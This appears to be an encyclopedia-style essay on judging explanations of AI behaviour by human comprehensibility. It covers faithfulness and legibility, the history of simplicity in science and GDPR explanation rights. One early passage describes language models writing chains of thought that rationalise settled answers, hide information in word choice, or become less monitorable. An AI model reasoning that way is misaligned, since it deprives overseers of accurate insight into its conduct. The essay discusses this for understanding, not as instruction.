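# Human comprehensibility as a test of explanations of AI behaviour

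## What it means to judge an explanation by whether people understand it

Human comprehensibility is one standard for judging explanations of what an artificial intelligence (AI) system has done. An explanation meets it when a stated group of readers can understand the explanation. The standard gets attention because many AI systems learn their behaviour from data instead of following rules that a programmer wrote, and even the people who build them often cannot say why a particular input led to a particular output. Explainable AI, the field that studies this problem, has a large literature but little agreement about what makes an explanation good. Langer, Oster and colleagues (2021), in *What Do We Want From Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)?*, collected more than a hundred publications that recommend explanations as a way to give people things they want from AI, such as fairness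 or grounds for trust. Most of them asserted the benefit without testing it.

A refused loan shows why agreement is hard. A bank's AI system turns down an application, and the applicant asks why. Besold and Uckelman (2018), in *The What, the Why, and the How of Artificial Explanations*, imagine the reply that the algorithm "outputted a 'no'", and compare it with telling a child who wants a second piece of candy "because I said so". Both replies give a true reason but no insight into how the decision came about.

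So the bank owes a better answer, but "better" could mean several things. The answer might match what the system computed. It might convince the applicant. The applicant might understand it well enough to change something and apply again. Or an auditor might be able to check it and catch a mistake, despite being a worse judge of credit risk than the system. An explanation can have any of these merits without the others, and much confusion comes from praising it for one and then relying on it for another.

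### What counts as an explanation

An explanation of behaviour is an account, given to somebody, of why a system produced a particular output. In *Interpretable to Whom?*, Tomsett, Braines and colleagues (2018) distinguish the explanation, the information the system provides, from the interpretation, the understanding somebody gains from it. A bank can give an applicant plenty of information about a decision without helping them understand it.

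An account of the cause can be true and still be inadequate as an explanation. Robbins (2019), in *A Misdirected Principle with a Catch*, points out that one can always explain a learning system's output by saying that the input resembled earlier inputs with the same label. In the loan case, the bank could say "your application resembled others that ended in default", but that fits every refusal it has issued. Robbins argues that people want the considerations that counted in their case, such as a high ratio of debt to income, because they can accept or challenge those. An explanation in this sense need not justify the decision. If the system refused the loan because of the applicant's skin colour, the explanation would show that the grounds were unacceptable, even if the applicant really was a bad risk and refusal was the right outcome.

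The loan system might be a fairly simple scoring program, but much of the present debate concerns language models. These programs learn from a very large body of text to predict what text comes next, and further training turns them into systems that answer questions, write code and carry out tasks. A language model is a long series of arithmetic operations on numbers that nobody set by hand. Explanations of what it does come from two main sources. One is the chain of thought, the reasoning that the model writes out before its answer, usually in something like ordinary prose. The other is the model's internals. Researchers record the numbers inside the model while it works and turn them into something a person can read, such as a sentence or a map of which parts of the input mattered most.

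A chain of thought looks like an explanation of a model's answer. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) treats its readability and its faithfulness to the computation as separate conditions, either of which can fail. The model may write a justification for an answer it had already settled on. Writing out steps may give it room to compute while the words describe some other process. Its choice of words may also carry information that no ordinary reader would notice. In some cases, chains of thought are also becoming harder to read. OpenAI, for example, has published excerpts from its models' reasoning with "plain-language interpretations" alongside. In September 2026 the company reported that its model GPT-6 Astra showed "a substantial decrease in chain-of-thought monitorability compared to previous models", meaning that an observer learns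 less about the model's conduct by reading its chain of thought.

### Comprehensibility, faithfulness, plausibility and legibility

Comprehensibility is how well a stated reader can understand an explanation, judged by what the reader can then do and not only by what the reader says. Muggleton, Schmid and colleagues defined it formally in 2018, and *Survey of explainable machine learning with visual and granular methods beyond quasi-explanations* (2020) reproduces their definition. For a population S and a rule or program P, the comprehensibility C(S, P) is the average accuracy with which members of S use P to classify new, randomly drawn cases after studying P briefly and then losing sight of it. At the bank, one would show applicants a lending rule, take it away, give them new applications and count how many they sorted as the rule requires. The result is a matter of degree and depends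 on the population, so the same rule can score much higher among credit officers than among applicants.

The idea behind this measure goes back to at least 1988, when the computer scientist Donald Michie called a learning system "ultra-strong" if it could teach a person what it had learned, so that the person did better than by studying the data alone. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) describes the first experiment to meet this standard, by Muggleton and colleagues. Participants could not reliably work out a concept from the training examples, but could apply it to new cases after reading the definition that a rule-learning program had found.

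Asking people whether they understand an explanation is a poor substitute for testing them, since they may only think they do. Langer and colleagues list tasks that researchers have used instead, such as having people predict what a system will output for a person with a given profile. Muggleton's measure tests whether people can apply the explanation, whereas this task tests whether they can predict the system's behaviour. Someone who has mastered a false explanation will predict the system badly, so a low score on the prediction task may mean that the explanation is false rather than unclear.

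Faithfulness is how far an explanation matches the process that actually produced the behaviour, while plausibility is how convincing it seems to its readers. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) complain that researchers often conflate the two. They argue that human opinion can only measure plausibility, because people who could tell whether an explanation matched the model would not need the explanation. They extend the point to human performance with an invented system that highlights the words that supposedly drove its answer. It highlights random meaningful words when the answer is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users soon get better at telling right answers from wrong ones, although every highlight misdescribes the model.

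Testing faithfulness therefore means interfering with the system. If the bank says it refused a loan because of the debt ratio, an engineer can lower the ratio in the application, leave everything else unchanged and run it again. If the application is still refused, that counts against the explanation but doesn't disprove it, since another fact might be enough to cause a refusal by itself. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) argues that any check must be able to refute the explanation. It notes that some methods produced the same "explanation" even after researchers had scrambled the model's learned numbers, which means those methods explain nothing about the model. Jacovi and Goldberg add that perfect faithfulness is probably impossible, because any explanation simpler than the process leaves something out. They suggest that researchers ask how faithful an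 explanation is, and for which inputs.

*Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) defines a plausible explanation as one that is convincing, whether or not the model was right and whether or not the explanation is faithful. Language models may be especially prone to giving plausible explanations. *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (2024) argues that the way developers train these models favours explanations of themselves that sound right over accurate ones.

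An output is legible, or checkable, if a less capable judge can check it and spot its errors. This sense of the term comes from *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (Kirchner, Chen and colleagues, 2024), which compares legibility to the written opinions that courts produce to support their rulings. The judge checks whether the answer is correct and may ignore how the system reached it. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) instead calls a chain of thought legible if a typical person can follow it unaided, even if the reasoning is wrong. This second sense is closer to comprehensibility. The difference matters because an auditor may follow every step of an argument without noticing that one of them is wrong.

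It is easy to invent an explanation of the refused loan that has one of the four properties and lacks the other three. Suppose the refusal in fact depended on the applicant's postcode.

The bank could hand over the full record of the arithmetic that the system performed. No explanation could be more faithful, but no one could follow it or be persuaded by it, and an auditor would never find an error in it. The bank could instead write that the applicant's "overall financial profile" fell short of its criteria. Many people would accept that explanation, but it misstates the process, gives the applicant no way to predict the next decision, and is too vague to check.

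Suppose a bank employee tells a rejected loan applicant that the bank refuses all applications that arrive on a Tuesday. A child could sort applications by that rule, so it is comprehensible, but it is false, nobody would believe it, and it has no bearing on whether the applicant would repay. Legibility can also occur without the other properties. Suppose that, after refusing the application, the bank supports its decision with a file of many thousand linked entries about past borrowers. A smaller AI can check the file and reject it if any entry is wrong, but no human can follow it or has any reason to find it convincing, and it does not describe how the refusal came about.

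### Judging the explanation and judging the action

People often use comprehensibility to judge an explanation, but at other times they use it to judge the action being explained. For example, an applicant may not understand a bank's letter explaining why it refused a loan. If people are judging the letter, the bank should write a better one, and the refusal stands in the meantime. If they are judging the refusal itself, and nobody can explain it understandably, the bank should not have refused the loan in that way.

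McCarthy Tétrault's *To Lead in AI, House of Lords Urges UK to stay nimble* quotes a 2018 committee of the House of Lords, the upper chamber of the British Parliament, as saying that it is "not acceptable to deploy" a system with a substantial impact on someone's life unless the system can explain its decisions. The committee held this view "even at the potential expense of power and accuracy".

Robbins agrees that whether an action is acceptable can depend on its explanation, but thinks that such rules apply to the wrong thing. A parent whose daughter hits her brother demands to know why, but lets it go if she breaks into a dance and cannot say why. An act needs an explanation because of the harm it can do, whoever or whatever performs it, so it makes no sense to require that children, or AI systems, be explicable in general. Robbins concludes that a decision that needs an explanation, such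 as refusing a loan, should not be given to an opaque learning system, but that such a system can be used to choose moves in a board game or to flag suspicious card payments, which the customer then confirms or denies.

The "catch" in the title of Robbins's paper is that a person can use an explanation to overrule a system only if they already know which considerations are acceptable. A bank that knows this, Robbins argues, could write those considerations into an ordinary program and do without machine learning. This doesn't seem to follow. A credit officer may know that debt should count and skin colour should not, without knowing how much weight debt deserves relative to forty other facts, and machine learning supplies those weights. This objection doesn't affect the claim that the demand for explanation applies to decisions.

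Judging actions by this test can rule out useful systems, as one of Robbins's own examples shows. A program that analyses emergency calls recognised cardiac arrest with 93 per cent accuracy, against 73 per cent for human operators, and was 30 seconds faster on average. A strict rule would prohibit its use because it does not provide reasons for its output. Robbins argues that the program can do no harm, since the operator might have missed the same cases without it. This is true as long as operators do not start to rely on it.

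Letting a system act only if people accept its explanation also creates a less visible problem. Its makers gain by producing explanations that people accept, and acceptance measures how plausible an explanation is. Jacovi and Goldberg describe a judge who reads a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend and believes a convincing account of the model's reasons. They suggest that this may be the worst case if the account is unfaithful.

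### Who has to understand

A test of whether people can understand an explanation has to specify which people. The briefing *Interpretable machine learning* (2020) reports that the Lords committee wanted AI to be "intelligible to developers, users and regulators", three audiences with different training and jobs. In the loan case, Tomsett and colleagues give separate roles to the people who build the system, the staff who operate it, the managers who make decisions based on its advice, the applicant, the earlier borrowers whose data trained it, and the officials who examine it. Seven possible readers matter most for the test of comprehensibility.

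| Reader | In the loan case | Use for the explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Child | The applicant's ten-year-old | Repeat the reason and apply it to a simple example |
| Lay person | A citizen with no training in AI or lending | Form a view on whether the bank's practice is acceptable |
| Affected person | The applicant | Contest the refusal, or change something and reapply |
| Domain expert | An experienced credit officer | Judge whether the stated reasons justify a refusal |
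| Developer | An engineer who built the system | Find faults and fix them |
| Overseer | The manager or regulator who must approve or reject what the system does | Approve, overrule or halt it |
| Another AI | A smaller model that checks refusals before they go out | Accept each case or flag it |

One person can fill several of these roles, and Tomsett and colleagues expect machines to fill more of them in time. An explanation that helps one reader can be useless to another. If the bank tells the applicant that the debt ratio was too high, the applicant knows what the words mean but, as Robbins observes, cannot tell whether that ratio was high enough to justify a refusal. A credit officer can make that judgement. Doran, Schulz and Besold (2017), in *What Does Explainable AI Really Mean?*, make a similar observation about doctors, who give a patient the main signs that point to a diagnosis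 and give colleagues the technical reasoning from test results to conclusion. Readers' interests can also conflict. An applicant who completely understood the scoring system could make an application look stronger than it is, which the lender has good reason to prevent.

### Necessary, sufficient, and for whom

People who write about the test disagree about whether an explanation must be comprehensible to be good, whether being comprehensible is enough to make it good, and whose comprehension counts.

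Besold and Uckelman hold that an AI system's output is an effective explanation when its user can understand it and act on it, it is accurate enough for the context, it is truthful enough, and it leaves the user feeling that the search for an explanation is over. Each condition is necessary, and the four together are sufficient. The last is an odd fit with the others, since a plausible falsehood can leave someone just as satisfied.

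The joke about Tuesdays shows that comprehensibility is not sufficient when an explanation is meant to describe the system. Explanations that people find clear may still be true more often, but that claim needs evidence. Whether comprehensibility is necessary is harder to settle with an example. Besold and Uckelman would deny that the full record of the system's arithmetic explains anything to the applicant, while someone who cares only about faithfulness could call it an excellent explanation that nobody can understand yet. High stakes do not settle the question either. Robbins thinks the possibility of harm is what creates the need for an explanation, whereas Kirchner and colleagues hold that in high-stakes settings a correct answer matters more than understanding how the system reached it.

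Both answers depend on who the reader is. An applicant may not understand an explanation that the credit officer can use, and if the system becomes better at judging loans than anyone at the bank, there may be no one who can follow its best reasons.

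## Simplicity in science and the maxim that a theory should be explainable to anyone

The argument from science that an explanation of AI must be flawed if ordinary people cannot follow it conflates two ideas with separate histories. The first is a rule for choosing between theories, which says to prefer the simpler of two that fit the facts equally well, whether or not an outsider can follow them. The second is the maxim that anyone who really understands a theory can explain it to a child. On this view, a theory is unfinished, or the person who holds it does not understand it, until an outsider can follow it.

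### The preference for simple theories

Aristotle held that, other things being equal, a demonstration is better if it needs fewer postulates. This idea is now called Ockham's (or Occam's) razor, after the fourteenth-century philosopher and theologian William of Ockham. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science quotes Ockham as writing that "plurality should not be posited without necessity". The better-known slogan, that entities are not to be multiplied beyond necessity, appears in none of Ockham's surviving works. *Science Philosophy and Practice* traces the slogan to a 1639 commentary by the Irish theologian John Ponce, and the name "Ockham's razor" to the Scottish philosopher William Hamilton in 1852.

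Ockham's own principle was also milder than the razor named after him. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *William of Ockham*, he used it only to withhold belief in things, never to deny that they exist. One of his examples was "Socrates is similar to Plato", which might seem to require a third thing, a similarity, in addition to the two men. Ockham answered that if both men are white, they are already similar, so we have no reason to believe in the third thing. He did not conclude that it doesn't exist. In his view, only God is necessary, and everything in creation need not have existed.

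Newton made the preference for simplicity a rule of physics. His first rule for studying nature is to admit no more causes than are true and sufficient to explain what we observe, and his second is to assign the same cause to effects of the same kind as far as possible. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Simplicity in the Philosophy of Science* describes how he applied these rules to the moon. He calculated how fast the moon would accelerate if it fell to the earth's surface, and the result matched the acceleration of ordinary falling bodies. One force was enough to explain both, so he concluded that gravity keeps the moon in its orbit.

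Newton based the rules on the claim that "Nature is simple", and in an unpublished manuscript he justified them on the grounds that God created the laws of nature. Few scientists would now justify a method that way. A group of earth scientists quoted in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy called the commitment to simplicity "largely an inheritance of 17th-century theology". The biologist Francis Crick thought Occam's razor was useful in physics but dangerous in biology.

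The physicist Ernst Mach justified simplicity in science without appealing to theology. In *The Economical Nature of Physical Inquiry*, an address to the Imperial Academy of Sciences in Vienna in 1882, he argued that a mind with "limited powers" can never take in the whole world and so has every reason to be economical. He regarded a law of nature as a condensed report of facts. Nobody could remember every case of light bending as it passes from air into glass, but someone who knows the general law and one number for that pair of materials can work out any of them. Mach also thought that science began in the manual arts, where people had to pass on what they had learned, and that concise descriptions save "the labor of instruction".

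The two histories come closest here, because Mach meant simplicity for a mind, though a trained one. He regarded mathematics as the most economical science because it saves its users so much thinking. He observed that students of mathematics often have the uncomfortable feeling that their pencil is more intelligent than they are, and the mathematician Euler confessed to the same feeling. So a method can be very economical even if the person using it does not understand why it works.

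### Parsimony and elegance

Philosophers distinguish two kinds of simplicity: parsimony, which is how few things or kinds of thing a theory posits, and elegance, which is how few and how concise its basic principles are. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Simplicity* points out that gaining one typically means losing some of the other. For example, when astronomers found that known planets were straying from their predicted orbits, they posited a planet that nobody had yet seen, Neptune. This added an object to the solar system but left the laws of motion as simple as before. Without the extra planet, they would have had to complicate the laws.

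Statisticians blur the distinction between parsimony and elegance by calling a theory parsimonious when it has few free parameters, which are the numbers that scientists set to fit the data. This is closer to elegance, since it concerns the theory's formulas. A circle has fewer free parameters than an ellipse, so a theory on which planets move in circles is more parsimonious in this sense than one on which they move in ellipses, even though it doesn't posit fewer planets.

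Two sides of a dispute can therefore both claim simplicity. In one set of experiments, chimpanzees competing with a human for food learned to reach for it in ways the human could not see or hear. One camp of psychologists concluded that chimpanzees form beliefs about what others see. Sceptics replied that the animals may only have learned how people behave, which requires one mental ability fewer. The first camp answered that their single hypothesis explains many experiments, whereas the sceptics need a new explanation for each. The same choice can arise with a language model, whose behaviour we could attribute to a single goal or to a long list of learned habits, and calling either account simpler does not settle the matter unless we know what is being counted.

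### When parsimony is evidence of truth

In *When is the simpler theory better?*, the philosopher Elliott Sober grants that simpler theories are easier to remember, manipulate and test. For him, "the hard problem" is explaining why a theory's simplicity should be relevant to what the world is like. Mach's economy of thought accounts for the practical advantages of simplicity but doesn't solve this problem.

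The razor is hard to dispute in one case, when part of a theory explains nothing. John Stuart Mill held that scientists should drop such a part, because data support a posit only if it helps to explain them. The laws of probability also favour leaving it out, since "A exists" can never be less probable than "A and B both exist". But this is a reason to say nothing about B rather than to deny that it exists. "A exists and B does not" is also a stronger claim than "A exists", and no law of probability makes it more likely than "A and B both exist". In most scientific disputes, the extra posit does help to explain the data, so Mill's reason does not apply.

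In biogeography, the more parsimonious theory left out a real cause. In 1761 the naturalist Buffon proposed that areas separated by natural barriers have distinct species, but some remote islands share species with distant continents. Darwin and Wallace explained both facts by migration and natural selection, with an occasional crossing by ocean current, wind or floating ice. Their opponents posited land bridges that had since vanished, and in the 1950s the biogeographer Croizat proposed that the land itself had moved. Darwin's theory made fewer assumptions, and critics accused the land-bridge theorists of inventing a bridge for every anomaly. Geologists have since established that continents do move.

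Dorothy Wrinch and Harold Jeffreys proposed in 1921 that, as a general rule, simpler equations are more probable before any evidence comes in, and Jeffreys later gave a formula for how much more probable. Straight lines, y = a + bx, would then start out more probable than parabolas, y = a + bx + cx². Karl Popper pointed out that every straight line also belongs to the second family, with c set to zero, so the second family cannot be less probable than the first. Requiring that c not be zero removes the contradiction. The axioms of probability then permit lines to be more probable than parabolas, but they give no reason to think so.

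Sober no longer looks for a general justification. His first book, in 1975, treated simplicity as a virtue in every scientific problem, but Velasco, in *Ockham's Razors*, notes that by 1988 he was arguing against that view. On his later view, parsimony is evidence of truth only where assumptions about the particular subject make it so. Steel (2016), in *Ockham's Razors*, a review of Sober's book of that name, gives the condition. Evidence E favours a simpler hypothesis S over a more complex one C if and only if

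P(E | S) > P(E | C),

that is, if the evidence is more probable supposing S than supposing C.

How much an observation supports the simpler explanation depends on the circumstances. Suppose that each of a neighbour's two lamps is off one evening in ten, and that tonight both are off. If one switch controls both lamps, the probability of this is one in ten. If each lamp has its own switch and is turned on and off independently, the probability is one in a hundred. The observation therefore favours the single switch by ten to one. But if the neighbour always turns both lamps off together, for example when going out, the probability is also one in ten with two switches, and the observation doesn't support the simpler wiring. Even in the first case, the single switch may still be improbable if electricians rarely wire houses that way.

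Biologists face the serious version of this problem when they reconstruct evolutionary family trees. One method prefers the tree that requires the fewest changes. All living birds have wings, for example, and it is simpler to suppose that they inherited them from a common ancestor than that wings evolved many times. In *Elliott Sober Responds on Foundations of Simplicity*, the philosopher says that some models of evolution guarantee that this method will rank trees as their likelihoods do. Other models do not, and biologists often have data for which counting changes and comparing likelihoods lead them to different trees. Counting changes is a good guide only if there are grounds for assuming the right kind of model. Downes quotes Sober's conclusion that the razor has "no unconditional and presuppositionless justification".

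### A worked example with no reader in it

Sober's other defence of simplicity concerns prediction. Scientists often have scattered points on a graph and want the curve that generated them. Measurements contain errors, so the true curve will miss some of the points. A curve with enough free parameters can go through all of them, but it will then follow the errors as well and do badly on new data. In 1973 the statistician Hirotugu Akaike proposed a way to balance fit against complexity, now called the Akaike information criterion:

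AIC = 2k − 2 ln L.

Here k is the number of free parameters, L is the likelihood (how probable the data are on the best-fitting curve of a given type), and ln is the natural logarithm. A lower score is better. Suppose that a scientist compares two curves:

| | k | ln L | 2k | −2 ln L | AIC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simpler curve | 2 | −50 | 4 | 100 | 104 |
| More complex curve | 7 | −47 | 14 | 94 | 108 |

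The simpler curve scores better, even though the complex one makes the data about twenty times as probable (a difference of 3 in ln L is a factor of e³, or roughly 20). Each extra parameter has to raise ln L by more than 1 to improve the score, and here five extra parameters raised it by only 3.

Penalties other than 2 per parameter are also defensible. The Bayesian information criterion charges ln n per parameter, where n is the number of data points, which comes to about 4.6 for a hundred points. If the complex curve had fitted better, with ln L = −44, it would have scored better than the simple one on Akaike's criterion (102 against 104) and worse on the Bayesian one (about 120 against 109). Sober and the philosopher Malcolm Forster see no real conflict, because the two measures may serve different aims, predictive accuracy for Akaike's and probable truth for the Bayesian one. Thomas Kuhn,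 the historian of science, thought the weight a scientist gives to simplicity is a matter of taste.

Whichever measure is used, both curves would get the same scores whether a child could understand them or nobody could. Surprise accounting, a recent attempt to measure how well an explanation of a neural network accounts for what the network does, also doesn't depend on whether anyone can understand the explanation. Fewer parameters may make a curve easier to understand, but the penalty for extra parameters is meant to stop the curve from fitting noise.

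### The passer-by, from Gergonne to Hilbert

The maxim about recounting a theory to a passer-by comes from a private letter that the French mathematician Joseph-Diez Gergonne wrote to Adolphe Quetelet on 25 February 1825. Barrow-Green and Siegmund-Schultze tracked down the letter in the archives of the Belgian academy (*The first man on the street*, 2016). Quetelet, a Belgian astronomer and statistician, had reduced the optics of mirrors and lenses to a few simple principles. Gergonne told him that he had long repeated to his students that science does not have the last word on a theory until one can recount it to a passer-by in the street.

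This was a compliment on a simplification, and it set a standard for when a theory is finished. Gergonne used the saying more harshly in December 1826, when he was asking William Henry Fox Talbot, later a pioneer of photography, for articles for his journal. He wrote that a formula or method that one cannot explain to a passer-by is dull and does not deserve to be published. Gergonne did not claim in either letter that a passer-by could judge whether a theory is true. He had also remarked in 1809 that the simplest ideas are not always the most familiar to the public.

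Quetelet printed the saying accurately in 1827, but Michel Chasles, the next person to use it, misquoted it in a history of geometry published in 1837. He added the requirement that one be able to explain the theory "in a few words", which is not in Gergonne's letter. A French book of quotations then credited the whole saying to Chasles.

The English mathematician Henry Smith brought the maxim to a wider audience in September 1873, in an address to the British Association for the Advancement of Science at Bradford. He attributed it to "an old French geometer", who used to say that a theory was not complete until you could explain it to the first man you met in the street. A local newspaper recorded laughter and cries of "hear, hear". Smith added that this was "a brilliant exaggeration". Five years later, William Spottiswoode suggested in another address that "the Frenchman's dictum" should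 hang, at least mentally, over the doors of the meeting rooms. In *Quote*, a post to a mailing list on word history, Landau (2019) reported finding the passage and guessed that the Frenchman was Henri Poincaré.

The most famous use of the maxim was in David Hilbert's lecture in Paris in August 1900, which listed unsolved problems for the new century. Hilbert quoted "an old French mathematician" in nearly Smith's words, then said that he would demand such clearness still more of a mathematical problem. The original German can also be read as "rather" instead of "still more". He focused on questions that people could grasp easily, and he seems to have doubted that the theories answering them could always be as clear.

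Gergonne's authorship is firmly established because the letter survives. The last link, from Smith to Hilbert, is an inference. No document shows that Hilbert read Smith's address, but the wording matches, and in January 1900 his friend Hermann Minkowski had advised him to read another address in the same volume of Smith's papers. Barrow-Green and Siegmund-Schultze also reject earlier guesses about who the old Frenchman was, including Hermite and Lagrange.

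### Barmaids, children and first-year students

Later versions of the maxim are attributed to more famous people on weaker evidence. The physicist Ernest Rutherford supposedly said that a discovery has no merit unless one can explain it to a barmaid. The earliest citation in O'Toole (2019), in *Quote*, comes from a memoir of Einstein that Edmund Whittaker published in 1955, eighteen years after Rutherford's death, and Whittaker only called it a "popular principle attributed to Rutherford". Ronald Clark's biography of Einstein later said that Rutherford "used to state" it. Sussex (1999) asked fellow linguists whether the scientist had been Rutherford or Lord Kelvin, and whether the woman had been a milkmaid or a nursemaid. Rutherford may well have said something of the kind, but the evidence is hearsay.

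Einstein is credited with two versions of the maxim, one about a six-year-old and one about a grandmother. The quotation site WIST found no source for either, and Today in Science History found no evidence that he said or wrote the grandmother version. The closest match is an anecdote in Clark's biography, in which Einstein told the physicist Louis de Broglie on a station platform in Paris that physical theories, "their mathematical expressions apart", ought to allow a description so simple "that even a child could understand them". citas.in's *No entiendes realmente algo a menos que seas capaz de explicárselo* traces the anecdote to de Broglie's own account in a book from 1962, decades after the conversation.

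Unlike the popular saying, that remark sets the mathematics aside, which is a large exception in physics, and it is about theories rather than whether a person understands one. Clark presents it as a reason Einstein refused to accept the purely statistical interpretation of quantum mechanics. If Clark is right, Einstein was judging whether a theory is acceptable by how easily it can be explained, and the interpretation that failed his test became the standard one in textbooks.

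Einstein's supposed warning in the other direction, that everything should be as simple as possible but not simpler, has a similar history. Strassler, in *Chapter 1, Endnote 2*, traces it to a 1950 interview with the composer Roger Sessions, who may have been paraphrasing Einstein.

The story about Richard Feynman is the best attested of the modern ones. His colleague David Goodstein asked him to explain why particles with spin one-half, such as electrons, obey Fermi-Dirac statistics. (One consequence is that no two electrons can be in exactly the same state.) Feynman promised to prepare a first-year lecture on it, but came back a few days later having failed. "That means we don't really understand it," he said. The blog post *If you can’t explain something in simple terms, you don’t understand it* reproduces Goodstein's account from a 1996 magazine excerpt. Feynman had died in 1988, so Goodstein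 was writing from memory, but he had taken part in the conversation himself.

Feynman's test was much easier to pass than Gergonne's, because first-year physics students at the California Institute of Technology know far more science than the first man in the street. The "we" who did not understand were physicists in general. Wolfgang Pauli had published a proof of the result in 1940, so Feynman evidently thought that one could have a proof and still lack understanding.

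### What follows from a simple explanation

The maxim, in its usual modern form, is that if you understand something, you can explain it simply. This means that if you can't explain it simply, you don't understand it, a conclusion Feynman drew about himself and his colleagues. The maxim doesn't imply that if you can explain something simply, you understand it. Every surgeon can hold a knife, for example, but that doesn't make everyone who can hold one a surgeon. The maxim gives even less support to the claim that if an explanation is simple, it is true.

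Even the valid step assumes that anyone who understands a theory can explain it to anyone else. This is doubtful, because explaining also takes skill and a listener who already knows something suitable to build on. Feynman said that he could not explain magnetic force in terms of anything more familiar to his listener because he did not understand it in such terms himself. There may be no more familiar terms that would work, in which case his failure was due to the subject and not to a gap in his knowledge.

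Even if everyone who understands a subject can explain it simply, how much a simple explanation shows depends on how many people can give one without understanding the subject. In a group where half understand it, if a tenth of the others can also explain it simply, hearing a simple explanation raises the probability that the speaker understands from 50 per cent to about 91 per cent. If four-fifths of the others can, the probability rises only to about 56 per cent.

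The blogger John Gruber reports that Apple expects engineers to explain complex technology simply, as proof that they understand it completely. The policy is reasonable if bluffing is hard and the listeners ask good questions. Language models can produce a simple account of almost anything on request, so a simple explanation from one is weaker evidence of understanding.

Parsimony does not guarantee that a theory is easy to grasp. Akaike's formula takes up less than a line, but most people would need some lessons in statistics to understand it. Mach's explanation was that a short expression in physics can contain an enormous amount of finished work. His example was the single idea of a potential, with its "swarm of well-ordered notions". Anyone can also make a theory short by inventing a word. If we define "Z-scoring" as whatever a bank's lending system computes, then "the system Z-scores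 applicants" is a complete theory of the system in four words, but nobody learns anything from it. Philosophers know this as the problem that simplicity depends on the choice of language. Information theory has partly solved the problem of how to measure a theory's length, but this does not help a reader understand the theory.

Darwin's theory shows the gap on a larger scale. OpenMind's *Cutting Down Ockham's Razor* lists its few assumptions: individuals vary, they pass on their variations, more are born than can survive, and those better suited to their surroundings are more likely to survive and reproduce. Most people can follow the list, but the evolutionary biology and genetics behind it are among the most challenging areas of science. Creationism, the belief that a supernatural maker produced all living things as they are today, is much simpler. It is false, even though a child can learn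 it in a minute and repeat it correctly.

An explanation can be easy to understand without being parsimonious. Mach recalled that ancient peoples filled nature with demons and spirits that had human feelings. This theory posits many beings, but anyone can understand a storm sent by an angry spirit, because everyone knows what anger is. People with beliefs of this kind were still burning others as witches while Kepler and Galileo were building modern physics. Psychologists have since tested people's preference for simple explanations, but familiarity may matter just as much. Everyone can understand the explanation that a chatbot refused a request because it was annoyed, since they know what annoyance is.

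## The view that the people affected must be able to understand

Many lawyers and consumer groups think an explanation of a decision about people is good only if those people can understand it, and European law now requires something close to this. On their view, an applicant whom a bank has turned down has a claim to understand the bank's reasons because the applicant has a stake in them, whereas Gergonne's passer-by had no stake in the theory.

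### Why the affected person has to understand

Suppose a lending system refuses an application because its records show a 2023 default that belongs to another person with the same name. The bank's engineers can trace the refusal to that entry, but they have no reason to doubt it. The applicant knows the default isn't hers, so she would recognise the mistake at once if somebody told her, in words she could follow, that it had counted against her. If the explanation reaches only the engineers, the error stays in the file.

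She also needs to understand the refusal before she can argue that it was unfair or unlawful. BEUC's *Consumers’ right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), a position paper from the federation of European consumer organisations, quotes the legal scholar Margot Kaminski: "If one has a right to correction, one needs to see errors." Similarly, she cannot use a right against discrimination unless she can see which factors went into the decision. The *Enlightenment 4.0 Business manual* (2025), published on the website of Austria's social ministry, tells companies that people often need an explanation before they can claim compensation or go to court.

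Understanding a decision is useful even to people who have no grounds to challenge it. BEUC cites another European ruling, according to which people should have enough information to decide whether "there is any point" in going to court. An applicant who learns that the bank refused her because of last year's bankruptcy may reasonably decide not to sue.

A critic could answer that people often rely on experts to understand things for them. Few patients can follow a pathology report, and few defendants can follow the statute they are charged under, but their doctors and lawyers can. Perhaps rejected applicants only need a regulator or a consumer adviser who can read the bank's records. That may work when enough money is at stake to pay for the expert, but it works badly for large numbers of small decisions. The leading European case on explanations concerned a phone contract at €10 a month.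 An adviser would also have to ask the client which of the recorded facts are wrong, and the client can't answer without knowing which facts counted.

The applicant needs to know which facts about her the system used, whether they helped or hurt her application, and what would have changed the result. The argument does not require her or anyone else to understand how the system works inside, and knowing how training produced the weights would not help her. Understanding alone does not give her a remedy, so BEUC wants regulators to tie the right to an explanation to the right to complain. It proposes that companies explain significant decisions without waiting for a request, and that a company which thinks it owes no explanation should have to give its reasons by a short deadline.

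### What the GDPR requires

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) is the EU's main privacy law. Article 12 requires organisations that process personal data to inform people in a "concise, transparent, intelligible and easily accessible form, using clear and plain language". The Article 29 Data Protection Working Party, the group of national regulators that issued guidelines on this duty, took "intelligible" to mean that an average member of the intended audience should understand the information. How simple the language must be therefore depends on the audience, so a notice to pension-fund managers can use terms that their customers would not understand.

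*General Requirements for the Information (Article 12 GDPR)*, a lawyer's commentary, finds that two obligations in Article 12 are in tension. The information must be correct and complete, and people must be able to understand it without excessive effort, but each detail added for completeness makes the text harder to read.

Other articles deal with automated decisions. Article 22 restricts decisions that are made without human involvement and have legal or similarly serious effects on someone. Where it permits them because a contract needs them or the person has consented, the person can give their own view, contest the outcome and ask for a human to step in. Article 15 entitles them to "meaningful information about the logic involved". For years lawyers disputed whether these provisions together gave people a right to an explanation of a particular decision. The words "obtain an explanation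 of the decision reached" appear only in Recital 71, which is part of the law's preamble. The preamble guides how courts read the law but isn't binding by itself.

### The Dun & Bradstreet ruling

The Court of Justice of the European Union, the EU's highest court, settled the dispute in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (February 2025). A phone company had refused the €10 contract to a customer identified as CK, relying on an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. When CK asked how the firm had reached its assessment, it sent her a score and told her that it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting". An Austrian court ruled in 2019 that this was not enough for her to understand the result. The firm added nothing, and the Vienna city authorities, who were supposed to enforce the ruling, decided that it had already told her everything it had to.

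The Vienna court that then took up the case noticed a more serious problem. The score CK had received showed very good credit, but the assessment that lost her the contract had treated her as unable to pay €10 a month. An ordinary reader could more or less follow the firm's reply, but there were clear signs that it did not describe what had happened.

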